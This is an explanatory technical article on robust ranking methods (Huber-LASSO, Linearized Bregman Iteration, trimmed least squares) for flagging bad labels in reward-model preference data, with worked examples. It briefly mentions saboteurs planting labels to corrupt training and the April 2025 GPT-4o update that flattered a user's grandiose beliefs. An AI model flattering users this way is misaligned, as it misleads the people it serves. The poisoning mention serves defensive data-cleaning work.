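# Sparse-outlier robust ranking as a filter for bad labels in reward-model training data

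## Preference labels and the ways they can be wrong

Developers train chat assistants partly on human judgements. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the one they think is better. That choice is a preference label, and a preference dataset holds thousands of them or more. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each response, and then train the assistant to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

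Some preference labels are wrong. Crowdsourcing researchers, who pay many lightly supervised people to compare pairs of images or videos, have a family of methods, usually called sparse-outlier robust ranking, for finding comparisons that clash with the ranking the rest support. These methods can also filter preference data, but whether they should remove a given label depends on why it clashes, and there are at least six possible reasons.

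### From comparisons to a reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a large open dataset. The team took prompts from real users, generated two responses to each with two of 17 language models, and had three to five annotators, from a pool of more than 6,400, rate each pair. The ratings ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. If five annotators gave +2, +2, +3, −2 and −3, the three positive ratings would be kept and the two negative ones would not affect the final label. Practitioners may well receive data that someone has already filtered by majority.

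Reward models are seldom trained on graded ratings. Early RLHF work collected judgements on an eight-point scale but reduced them to binary choices for training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The chosen response may be incorrect, because it only has to be judged better than the other one.

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

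P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. In the classical version, each item has its own score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a reward model the score is a function of the prompt and the response, so the network can score responses that nobody ever compared.

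Training starts from an existing language model, to which the developer adds a small layer that outputs a single number. The network scores both responses in a pair. The margin, m, is the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other, and the log loss for that label is

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, usually in one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. The loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 3.05 at a margin of −3. Each label pushes its own margin upwards with a force of 1 − σ(m), which is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at −3. A label at odds with the scores at −3 therefore pushes about twenty times as hard as one consistent with them at 3, so a few bad labels can pull the fit away from many good ones.

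### Disagreement that the model expects

The Bradley–Terry model treats preference labels as random. If two responses' true scores differ by 1, a careful annotator picks the stronger with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Out of 1,000 labels on such pairs, about 270 will therefore favour the weaker response even when no annotator is careless. Voting reduces this variation only slowly. A majority of three annotators still favours the weaker response 18% of the time, and a majority of five does so 12% of the time.

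Many labels in a dataset can be wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels with the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the label that the true scores alone would have given. People are somewhat inconsistent too. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs again after three days, they chose the same side 68% of the time.

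Removing these labels would be a mistake, because they carry the information about how far apart two responses are. A 73 to 27 split gives a fitted margin of 1. Without the minority labels, the log loss for that pair has no finite minimum, so the fit pushes the two scores apart for as long as training continues.

### Six sources of a contradicting label

A label can contradict the fitted scores because of honest variation, but it can also be a slip, a mistake by someone who was trying. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same exchange twice, once at 47 on a 100-point scale and once at 1. The AI had merely repeated the prompt, so the annotator probably wasn't reading closely when they gave the 47.

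Careless or position-biased annotators produce many bad labels. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) studied 94 volunteers who looked at pairs of photographs and said which person was older. One clicked the left photograph 63 times and never clicked the right. In a separate image-quality task, every annotator who clicked only one side chose the left, and the team traced this to the platform, where the left button was the default. Other annotators favour one side only when they are tired or the pair is hard, and simply inspecting their clicks will not catch them.

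Differences in taste are distinct from labeling errors. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and they prefer rewriting the question to filtering the answers. Some projects deliberately collect such differences. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), came from 3,603 annotators in five countries who were told to rely solely on their own opinion.

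A valid minority preference is a considered preference that a small share of annotators hold and most others disagree with. For example, a blind annotator who uses a screen reader might mark down every response laid out as a table, while nearly everyone else likes tables.

The last kind of wrong label is the planted label, which someone enters to change what the model learns. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) gives the example of annotators who mark hate speech as desirable in the training data for a content-moderation system.

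A filter should remove slips, careless labels and planted labels but keep honest variation. Differing taste and valid minority preferences are not errors, and deleting them represents them even worse than a single score does. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators with no preference, who don't fit neatly into any of the six categories. One of their annotators rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a pairwise task, such answers would be roughly like coin tosses, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a margin near zero.

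Labels from all six sources can look the same. Suppose 100 annotators judge one pair, and 95 choose A and five choose B. The fitted margin in favour of A is log(95/5), or about 2.9. Each label for B has the same residual, 0.95, which is the difference between the recorded comparison and what the fitted scores predict for it. These data could come from five slips, a bored annotator with five accounts, five people with screen readers, five saboteurs, or 100 careful annotators and a true margin of 2.9, and no calculation on these labels alone can tell which.

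Knowing who judged each comparison helps identify bad labels, but according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference dataset usually stores only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Xu and colleagues did have annotator identities. In a reading-difficulty task, two of their annotators clicked left in all six of their comparisons. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six and the other on three, and the method marked only the latter as biased. That is sensible but thin evidence, since an annotator with unusual taste who happened to prefer the left-hand option each time would have looked just as biased. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also reports a more general limit, shown by Qin and colleagues. When annotators differ, pairwise labels alone cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them, and rankings of three or more responses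 are necessary.

### The sparse-outlier assumption

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, write each comparison as the sum of the difference between two scores that all annotators share, a modest everyday error, and an exceptional error that is zero for most comparisons and large for the rest. The exceptional error is the outlier variable, an extra parameter attached to one comparison that absorbs its misfit. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) attributes these exceptional errors to different test conditions, human error or abnormal variation in the content. Bukharin and colleagues apply the same idea to reward-model training.

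The assumption gets its power from the way errors and honest variation depend on the margin. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats mislabelled data, where each label flips with a fixed probability, separately from uncertain data, where the comparison itself is ambiguous. A fixed flip rate stays the same however lopsided the pair is, whereas honest variation dies away. Suppose that slips flip 5% of all labels, and that everything else follows the Bradley–Terry model:

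| True score difference | Careful annotators who pick the weaker response | Slips as a share of all labels for the weaker response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 13% |
| 2 | 12% | 28% |
| 3 | 5% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 89% |

A filter that deleted every label contradicting the ranking would remove seven good labels for each slip on close pairs, though it would nearly always be right on very lopsided ones. Sparse-outlier methods therefore flag only large misfits, so they will miss most slips on close pairs.

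Each part of the assumption can fail. There may be no common ranking, because annotators' tastes differ or because preferences run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. The noise may also depend on the prompt or the annotator. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes disagreement as higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift systematically with the annotator's state during the work. Finally, the noise may be biased in one direction. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, and excluding the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6%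 of prompts.

Errors that many annotators share are the most likely to mislead a practitioner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions annotators who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most annotators do this, confident wrong answers score high, and a careful annotator who objects becomes the outlier.

### What a bad label does later

Developers use a reward model to train a policy, the RLHF term for the language model that writes the responses. That training searches for whatever scores highest, so a few faults in the reward model do more harm than they would if it only scored typical responses. If the reward model overrates one response in a hundred by enough to put it above all the sound ones, the chance of getting an overrated response rises from 1% for a single random draw to 63% for the top scorer among 100 draws. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy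 Preference* describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where policy optimisation amplifies the erroneous patterns that reward models tend to memorise from noisy labels.

Lambert describes an experiment from Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert also discusses the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model told a user who felt like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". He thinks preference data that overweights support relative to accuracy can reinforce such behaviour. If so, the fault is a bias across many labels, and a sparse-outlier filter would leave it in place or make it slightly worse by removing the labels that go against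 it.

### The decisions, in order

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, divide the cleaning of preference data into two steps: identify the unreliable labels, then remove or flip them. Their formal definition sorts all data into high quality and low quality, which leaves no obvious place for a valid minority preference. In practice, a person cleaning a dataset has more to settle than that:

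1. What the labels should measure, and so which of the six sources count as errors. A dataset of personal opinions and a dataset of factual judgements call for different answers.
2. Whether the comparison graph, the network of responses and the comparisons between them, has enough overlap for one label to contradict others.
3. Where to put the outlier variables: in a separate ranking of the responses, or inside the reward model during training.
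4. How high to set the penalty, the price of a non-zero outlier variable. A higher penalty flags fewer labels.
5. What the flagged labels are. Somebody has to read a sample, and check whether they cluster on particular annotators, groups or kinds of prompt.
6. What to do with them: remove, flip, send back for a new judgement, give less weight, or keep.
7. Whether the cleaning helped, by comparing reward models trained with and without it on labels that the filter never touched.

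## How Huber-LASSO ranking flags suspect comparisons

Huber-LASSO ranking gives every item a score and every comparison an outlier variable, and fits them all at once. *Robust Evaluation for Quality of Experience in Crowdsourcing* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2013) introduced it for judgements of video and image quality, and *Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu and colleagues) added faster algorithms. To see how it works, suppose four responses to one prompt have the true order A, B, C, D, and annotators have labelled each of the six pairs once.

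### Least-squares ranking

The model describes one annotator's comparison of items i and j as

Y = θ(i) − θ(j) + γ + ε.

Y is +1 if the annotator prefers i and −1 if they prefer j. The θs are the scores, γ is the outlier variable and ε is ordinary noise.

These scores have a different scale from Bradley–Terry scores. The average of many ±1 labels on a pair is the share of annotators who prefer i minus the share who prefer j, so a 73 to 27 split is a gap of 0.46, whereas its Bradley–Terry margin is 1. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) lists other codings, including the log-odds of each pair, which would restore the Bradley–Terry scale. But log-odds need several labels per pair and are infinite when the annotators are unanimous.

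If there were no outliers, the natural fit would be the scores that minimise the sum of squared residuals, Σ (Y − θ(i) + θ(j))², with the scores constrained to add up to zero. This is Jiang and colleagues' method, which later papers call HodgeRank. It only requires solving a linear system with one unknown per item. With exactly one label for every pair, an item's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of items. The correct labels in the example give A, B, C and D the scores 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75.

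Now suppose the annotator who compared A with D chose D by mistake. A's score falls to 0.25, the same as B's, because each has two wins and one loss. C and D each have one win and two losses, so both score −0.25. The fit no longer ranks A above B or C above D.

| Comparison | Recorded | Predicted by the scores | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A–C | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| A–D | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
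| B–C | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| B–D | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C–D | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The wrong label has the largest residual. It also shifts the scores towards itself, which reduces its own residual and gives two correct labels, A–B and C–D, residuals of 1.

### The cyclic component

The residuals for each item add up to zero when their signs are taken relative to that item. A's, for example, are +1, +0.5 and −1.5. If an item's residuals did not add up to zero, changing its score would improve the fit.

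The residuals from least squares therefore form a set of closed loops. This example has three: A over B over D over A, A over C over D over A, and A over B over C over D over A. Each has a strength of 0.5, and all three include D's win over A, so their strengths add up to that comparison's residual of 1.5. Together, the loops make up the cyclic component, the part of the data that no single set of scores can explain. Jiang and colleagues divide it further into triangular loops and longer loops that triangles cannot account for. The second kind can occur only when some pairs have not been compared.

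They treat the size of the cyclic component as a measure of how far to trust the ranking. In the example, the squares of the six labels add up to 6, and the cyclic component accounts for 5 of that. With the correct labels it would still account for 1, because coding every preference as ±1 creates some apparent inconsistency. No scores can put A one point above B, B one point above C and A only one point above C.

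Jiang and colleagues also warn that cycles can arise without errors. One majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even when every voter is consistent. The three items then all score zero and all three comparisons have residuals of 1, so the data provide no reason to pick one comparison as the outlier.

### Huber's loss and the outlier variables

In a least-squares fit, the pull of a comparison on the scores grows in proportion to its residual. Peter Huber's loss, a standard tool of robust statistics, puts a ceiling on that pull. For a residual r and a threshold λ it is

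- r²/2, if |r| ≤ λ
- λ|r| − λ²/2, if |r| > λ.

The Huber loss penalises residuals up to λ quadratically, as least squares does, and larger ones linearly. A comparison with a residual above λ therefore influences the fit no more than one with a residual of exactly λ. A very large λ gives ordinary least squares, and as λ approaches zero the fit approaches one that minimises the sum of absolute residuals.

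Nothing in this formula mentions outlier variables, but they are there implicitly. Fix the scores and look at a single comparison with residual r. Give it an outlier variable γ that may absorb part of the misfit at a price of λ per unit. The total cost is

½(r − γ)² + λ|γ|.

For a positive residual r, increasing γ slightly lowers the squared-error term at rate r − γ and raises the penalty at rate λ. If r is at most λ, increasing γ from zero never reduces the total, so γ stays at zero and the total loss is r²/2. If r is larger than λ, the total falls until γ = r − λ, where it equals λ²/2 + λ(r − λ), or λr − λ²/2. Negative residuals work the same way with the signs reversed, so the minimized total is exactly Huber's loss.

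Minimising Huber's loss over the scores therefore gives the same scores as minimising

½ Σ (Y − θ(i) + θ(j) − γ)² + λ Σ |γ|

over the scores and the outlier variables together. The second expression is a LASSO problem, which means a least-squares fit with a charge on the absolute size of some parameters. A charge of this form sets many of them to exactly zero. Huber's threshold has become the penalty, and the method flags a comparison if its residual exceeds λ in absolute size.

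*Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) proves the equivalence for regression in general and credits earlier versions to Gannaz and Antoniadis. It also describes an easy iterative method that fits the scores, shrinks each residual towards zero by λ to get the outlier variables, subtracts those from the data, and fits again. With λ = 1 in the four-item example, the first round sets the outlier variable on A–D to −0.5. Subtracting it weakens the wrong label, so A rises, D falls and the residual grows. The next rounds give −0.75 and −0.875, and the values converge to −1. The scores are then 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5, which put the items in their true order.

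### Splitting the problem in two

Xu and colleagues find the outliers first and then compute the scores. For any values of the outlier variables γ, the best scores are the least-squares fit to the corrected data, Y − γ, and the residual is the cyclic component of Y − γ. They can therefore estimate γ without the scores, by minimising half the squared size of that component plus λ Σ |γ|. They then compute the scores by ordinary least squares on the corrected data.

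The method looks for a few label changes that would remove most of the loops. In the example, changing A–D weakens all three loops, and no other change does as much.

The steps in practice are:

1. Fit the scores by least squares and take the residuals.
2. Start with a penalty so high that every outlier variable is zero, then lower it and record the order in which the variables become non-zero.
3. Settle on a penalty, or on a percentage of labels to flag. (How to do that is a large question of its own, since it depends on how common the errors are.)
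4. Subtract the outlier variables from the data and fit the scores again.

In the example, the outlier term for A–D becomes non-zero when the penalty drops below 1.5. A–D is the only flagged label until the penalty reaches 0.5, when the correct labels on A–B, B–C and C–D would all be flagged at once.

Xu and colleagues also made the problem smaller by using one outlier variable for all labels in the same direction on the same pair, since those labels have the same residual. A set of 16 videos has 120 pairs, and so needs at most 240 outlier variables, however many annotators take part. The shortcut doesn't change the answer, because even without it the method flags either all the labels in the same direction on a pair or none of them.

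### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose the annotators got A–D right and B–C wrong. The labels then have A beating everyone, C beating B and D, and B beating only D. They give a consistent order, A, C, B, D, with scores of 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. The residuals are the same as with correct labels, except that B and C are exchanged. Because the wrong label isn't part of any loop, Huber-LASSO can't single it out at any penalty.

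Anyone who removed the label with the largest residual anyway would have to choose among four tied at 0.5 (A–C, C–B, B–D and A–D), three of which are correct.

The other possible slips are no more encouraging:

| Reversed label | What the six labels look like | Largest residuals |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C or C–D | A consistent order with two neighbours exchanged | Four tied at 0.5, one of them wrong |
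| A–C | A circle among A, B and C | Three tied at 1, one of them wrong |
| B–D | A circle among B, C and D | Three tied at 1, one of them wrong |
| A–D | Two circles that share A–D | A–D alone, at 1.5 |

So the method identifies one of the six possible errors, narrows two more down to three suspects, and misses the other three entirely.

Repeated labels make errors much easier to find. If each pair has ten labels and one of the ten on B–C is wrong, the other nine still keep B ahead of C by 0.4. The wrong label then has a residual of 1.4, while no correct label has a residual above 0.6. To find an error, the method needs other evidence about the same two items, either from direct comparisons or through a chain of comparisons. A dataset with two responses per prompt and one label per pair has no such evidence.

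### Bias, and refitting to remove it

Even if the flags are right, the scores estimated with them are biased. The outlier variable stops growing when a misfit of λ remains, so part of each bad label's error still affects the scores. In the example, the outlier variable on A–D is −(3 − 2λ) for any penalty λ between 0.5 and 1.5, but it should be −3 to absorb the whole misfit.

| Fit, with A–D reversed | A | B | C | D | Outlier variable on A–D |
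|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | none |
| Huber-LASSO, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Huber-LASSO, λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −2 |
| A–D removed, then least squares | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.00 | −3 (implied) |

The simplest remedy, in the last row, is to use the LASSO only to locate the outliers, then delete the flagged labels and run least squares on the rest. Xu and colleagues call this LASSO+L2. It removes the bias if the flags are right, but does worse than the plain Huber fit if they are wrong, because deleting a good label removes the influence it still had on the fit.

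She and Owen describe a more serious problem than bias. On a well-known artificial test set of 75 observations, ten of them outliers, the LASSO version flagged four good observations and none of the outliers. They report that no choice of penalty would have fixed this. The outliers had high leverage, so they could pull the fit toward themselves and leave other points with the large residuals. Replacing the shrinking step with a hard threshold, which sets small residuals to zero and keeps large ones at full size, identified exactly the ten outliers.

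How much this matters for preference labels depends on the comparison graph. When every pair has the same number of labels, each label's leverage is the number of items minus one, divided by the number of labels. In the four-item example that is 3/6, or 0.5, which is why a wrong label that moved the data by 2 changed its own residual by only 1. With 16 videos and 3,840 labels, the leverage is 0.004, so a single label hardly moves the fit. High leverage is a danger when an item has few comparisons.

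*Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model* (2019) gives a more favourable theoretical result for regression in which few coefficients are non-zero and an adversary may corrupt a limited number of labels. In this setting, Huber's loss with a LASSO penalty on the coefficients comes within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable accuracy. The corrupted labels add an error proportional to their share of the sample.

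### Linearized Bregman Iteration

The LASSO is also slow. It has one outlier variable per comparison, or per pair and direction after grouping, and to see the order in which labels become suspect one has to solve the problem across a whole range of penalties. Linearized Bregman Iteration, or LBI, produces the order in a single run and with less bias. It keeps a running total for each comparison:

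1. Set every outlier variable and every running total to zero. Choose a small step size and a large constant κ.
2. Subtract the current outlier variables from the data, fit the scores by least squares, and take what is left over.
3. Add the leftover for each comparison, multiplied by the step size, to that comparison's running total.
4. If a running total lies between −1 and 1, set the outlier variable to zero. Otherwise set it to κ times the amount by which the total has gone beyond 1 or −1.
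5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop early.

A comparison that the scores persistently fit badly accumulates a large total misfit and crosses the threshold first. Its outlier variable then grows until it has absorbed all of the misfit, whereas the LASSO would have stopped λ short. *Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions* (Osher, Ruan and colleagues, 2014) shows the difference with a single observation y. Once y is large enough to give a nonzero estimate, the LASSO's estimate is y − λ, while the Bregman method's estimate approaches y, and does so faster when κ is larger.

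Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. In the four-item example, with very small steps and a very large κ, A–D has a leftover of 1.5, so its total reaches the line at time 2/3. Its outlier variable then moves almost at once to −3, and the scores become 1, 0.25, −0.25 and −1, the same as after deleting the label. Nothing else changes until time 2, when the correct labels on A–B, B–C and C–D reach the line together. Stopping between those times flags only A–D and gives unbiased scores.

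Time in LBI corresponds to 1/λ in the LASSO. The LASSO flagged A–D at a penalty of 1.5 and the three correct labels at 0.5, and LBI flagged the same two groups at times equal to the reciprocals of those penalties. LBI users must therefore choose when to stop instead of how high to set the penalty, which is no easier. Osher and colleagues prove that some stopping point recovers the right set of outliers under nearly the same conditions as the LASSO needs.

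LBI does, however, handle larger problems. Xu and colleagues tested it by reconstructing an image of 29,322 pixels from 346,737 noisy comparisons between nearby pixels. A tenth of the comparisons contained large errors. None of the LASSO packages they used could handle the problem, but LBI reconstructed the image with a mean squared error of 0.17%, against 1.66% for least squares.

### Iterative least trimmed squares

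A third remedy gives up outlier variables altogether. Someone decides in advance on a number K of labels to discard, and the algorithm looks for the scores that fit the remainder best. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* does this with iterative least trimmed squares, or iLTS:

1. Keep all the labels.
2. Fit the scores by least squares to the labels currently kept.
3. Calculate the residual of every label, including those currently set aside, and set aside the K with the largest squared residuals.
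4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the algorithm returns to a selection that it has already tried.

A label set aside in one round can come back in the next. With K = 1, the four-item example takes two rounds. The first sets A–D aside. The second fits the other five labels, which gives A–D a residual of −3, and the selection stays the same. With K = 2, the algorithm would also discard a correct label, since it always discards K labels.

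iLTS has no bias from shrinking, because the discarded labels have no influence on the scores. It always stops after finitely many rounds, though possibly at a selection that is only better than similar ones. Finding the best selection of all is computationally intractable in the worst case. A close relative, iterative hard thresholding, subtracts the K largest residuals from the data instead of dropping the labels, and has no general guarantee of stopping.

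The main attraction of iLTS is its speed. On 100 simulated datasets of 3,000 comparisons, with a tenth of them reversed, it took 0.63 seconds in total, while the LASSO took 37.5. These simulations used the true number of outliers, K, which is unknown for real data. An adaptive version, aLTS, estimates K. It fits the scores, counts the labels that point the other way, and removes three-quarters of that number, then removes slightly more each round until the number removed reaches the count. If the ranking is right, aLTS ends up treating every label that contradicts it as an outlier. That makes sense when true preferences never vary, but on Bradley–Terry data it would discard all the genuine variation.

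### What the method flagged in video-quality data

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 38,400 comparisons by 209 observers. They used ten videos, each in an original and 15 degraded versions. Together, the observers compared every pair of versions of each video 32 times, giving 3,840 labels per video. Nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the team could only judge whether the method's flags seemed sensible.

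For the first video, LBI and the LASSO each flagged the 5% of labels whose outlier terms became non-zero first. All of these labels ranked a worse version above a better one, and most compared versions far apart in quality. The earlier a method flagged a label, the wider the gap tended to be. The two methods differed only on the last few labels they flagged.

This pattern follows largely from the arithmetic, so it is less reassuring than it looks. With ±1 coding, a label that goes against a gap of d has a residual of 1 + d, so labels that go against the widest gaps must come first. The best and worst versions were 1.52 apart, and 31 of the 32 observers who compared them chose the better one. The remaining label has a residual of 2.52, the largest in the set. By the least-squares scores, 189 of the 3,840 labels (4.9%) go against a gap of more than 0.5, so a 5% cut removes roughly those. Many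 are probably slips, since it is hard to see why a careful observer would prefer the worst version to the original. But the 189 also include 13 of the 32 labels comparing versions 7 and 16, and carelessness is a less likely explanation for that much disagreement.

The effect on the scores shows how much bias the LASSO leaves in:

| Version | Least squares | Huber-LASSO | LBI | LASSO+L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
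| 1 | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| 13 | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| 3 | −0.223 | −0.236 | −0.292 | −0.302 |
| 12 | −0.250 | −0.256 | −0.278 | −0.280 |

Huber-LASSO moved version 1's score less than a quarter of the way from its least-squares value to its value after refitting, while LBI moved it nearly all the way. Versions 3 and 12 swapped places under LBI and LASSO+L2 but not under Huber-LASSO.

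The direct votes give mixed evidence on whether such changes of order are improvements. Of the 32 observers who compared versions 3 and 12 directly, 21 preferred 12, and only the cleaned ranking agrees with them. For *River Bed*, another of the ten videos, removing 5% of the labels reversed three pairs against the direct majority. It put version 10 above 15, although 20 of 32 observers had preferred 15; version 11 above 2, although 18 had preferred 2; and version 16 above 3, although 17 had preferred 3. Indirect comparisons can be right when a narrow direct majority is wrong. New judgements supported one such reversal in the team's image data, but no one collected any for these videos.

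As the method flags more labels, it begins to flag labels on pairs that are nearly tied. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* used aLTS to estimate the number of outliers for the first video, which came to 716, or 19% of its labels, and set the LASSO and iLTS to flag about as many. All the methods flagged the same labels except on the comparison between versions 3 and 4. Seventeen observers had preferred version 4 and 15 had preferred version 3, but version 3 was slightly ahead in the overall ranking. The LASSO and iLTS flagged the 17 labels favoring version 4 because they select labels only by the size of the residual, which was about 1.07 for those labels and 0.93 for the other 15 by the original scores. aLTS flagged the 15 labels favoring version 3. Either way, the filter discarded about half the labels on a pair that the observers could barely tell apart.

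Xu and colleagues also ranked basketball teams from the 1,230 games of the NBA's 2010–11 regular season, using the point difference in each game as the comparison. The first 13 games flagged had all been recorded correctly. They included four heavy losses by the Atlanta Hawks, one of them 100–59. Removing the 13 games lifted the Hawks from 18th to 15th.

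## Checking whether the dataset has enough overlapping comparisons

Xu and colleagues had 3,840 labels for ranking 16 versions of a video, but preference datasets usually have more responses than labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels. A separate ranking of the responses can't find any errors in such data, and counting the responses and labels will show this before anyone fits a model.

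### Counting the loops

Draw the comparison graph with one point for each response to each prompt and one link for each label, so that five labels on one pair make five links. A connected part is a group of responses joined by links, directly or through other responses. The cyclic component then has dimension

labels − responses + connected parts.

The number of independent ways the labels can conflict equals the number of labels, minus the number of responses, plus the number of connected parts in the comparison graph. Each response has one adjustable score, but adding the same amount to every score in a connected part changes no prediction, so each part has one fewer useful score than it has responses. Whatever these scores cannot fit is the cyclic component, which Huber-LASSO uses to find outliers.

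Different prompts normally form separate parts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that in the Bradley–Terry model, too, each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero point.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, each with one pair of responses and one label. It then has 1,000 labels, 2,000 responses and 1,000 parts, so the dimension is 1,000 − 2,000 + 1,000 = 0. Scoring the preferred response in each pair 0.5 and the other −0.5 reproduces every label exactly. All the residuals are therefore zero, and the method flags nothing at any penalty, even if half the labels are wrong.

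With k labels on one pair, the dimension is k − 2 + 1, or k − 1. If two labels contradict each other, nothing shows which one is wrong until a third label breaks the tie.

If annotators compare every pair among K responses once, there are K(K−1)/2 labels and one part, so the dimension is (K−1)(K−2)/2. For the four responses in the earlier example this is 3, one for each loop. For any K, if one label is wrong and its two responses are g places apart in the true order, its least-squares residual has absolute size 1 + (2g − 4)/K, while the largest among the correct labels is 1 whenever g is at least 2. The wrong label therefore has a larger residual than every correct label only if its responses are three or more places apart.

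| Responses, each pair compared once | Labels | Cyclic dimension | Single errors that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 of 6 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 6 of 15 |
| 9 | 36 | 28 | 21 of 36 |

The total for a dataset can look adequate even when the overlap is concentrated in a small part of it. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 prompts with one pair each, of which 9,000 have one label and 1,000 have five. The dimension is 14,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 = 4,000, all of it from the 1,000 prompts with five labels. The filter will not flag any of the other 9,000 labels, because there are no comparisons that could contradict them. It is safer to count prompt by prompt, and to report labels that lie on no loop as unchecked instead of clean.

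### Repeated labels on one pair

When the only overlap comes from several people judging the same pair, Huber-LASSO reduces to a very simple rule. Suppose a share p of the annotators, more than half, prefer A to B. Their labels are +1 and the others are −1. The least-squares gap between the two scores is the average label, p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The residuals are then

- for a majority label, 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p)
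- for a dissenting label, −1 − (2p − 1) = −2p.

The method flags the dissenting labels when 2p exceeds λ. Flagging them changes the fit but not this condition. The gap widens to 1 − λ(1 − p)/p, which leaves each majority label with a residual of λ(1 − p)/p. This is less than λ, so the method never flags the majority, however low the penalty λ is.

| Votes | Majority share | 2p | Dissent at λ = 1 | Dissent at λ = 1.5 |
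|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 1.20 | flagged | kept |
| 2–1 | 67% | 1.33 | flagged | kept |
| 3–1 | 75% | 1.50 | flagged | kept |
| 4–1 | 80% | 1.60 | flagged | flagged |
| 31–1 | 97% | 1.94 | flagged | flagged |

Xu and colleagues suggest λ = 1 as a simple setting for two-way choices, which on a single pair removes every dissenting label. At λ = 1.5, the method removes dissenting labels only where the majority exceeds 75%. With three or four labels, a majority that large is always unanimous, so there is nothing to remove. A team with four labels per pair therefore has only two settings worth considering. A λ of at least 1 but below 1.5 deletes the dissenting label from every 3–1 pair, and a λ of 1.5 or more deletes no labels.

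This is a form of majority vote, and counting votes would give the same result without optimisation. The penalty only sets how large a majority must be before the method flags the minority's labels, whether those annotators were careless or had thought carefully. Deleting the flagged labels and refitting also creates an odd jump in the estimated gap. At λ = 1.5, a pair that split 74 to 26 keeps its gap of 0.48, while a pair that split 76 to 24 gets a gap of 1, as if everyone had agreed.

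The damage is worse on the Bradley–Terry scale, because a pair whose dissenting labels have all been removed has no finite best-fitting margin. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general condition that separate scores are identifiable only if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other.

Much of the dissent removed this way would be normal disagreement among careful annotators. If two responses' true scores differ by 1, four careful annotators will split 3–1 48% of the time. With a penalty just under 1.5, the filter deletes the dissenting label from every pair split this way, although nobody made a mistake. In about 6% of all pairs with this score difference, the deleted label is the only one that favoured the stronger response.

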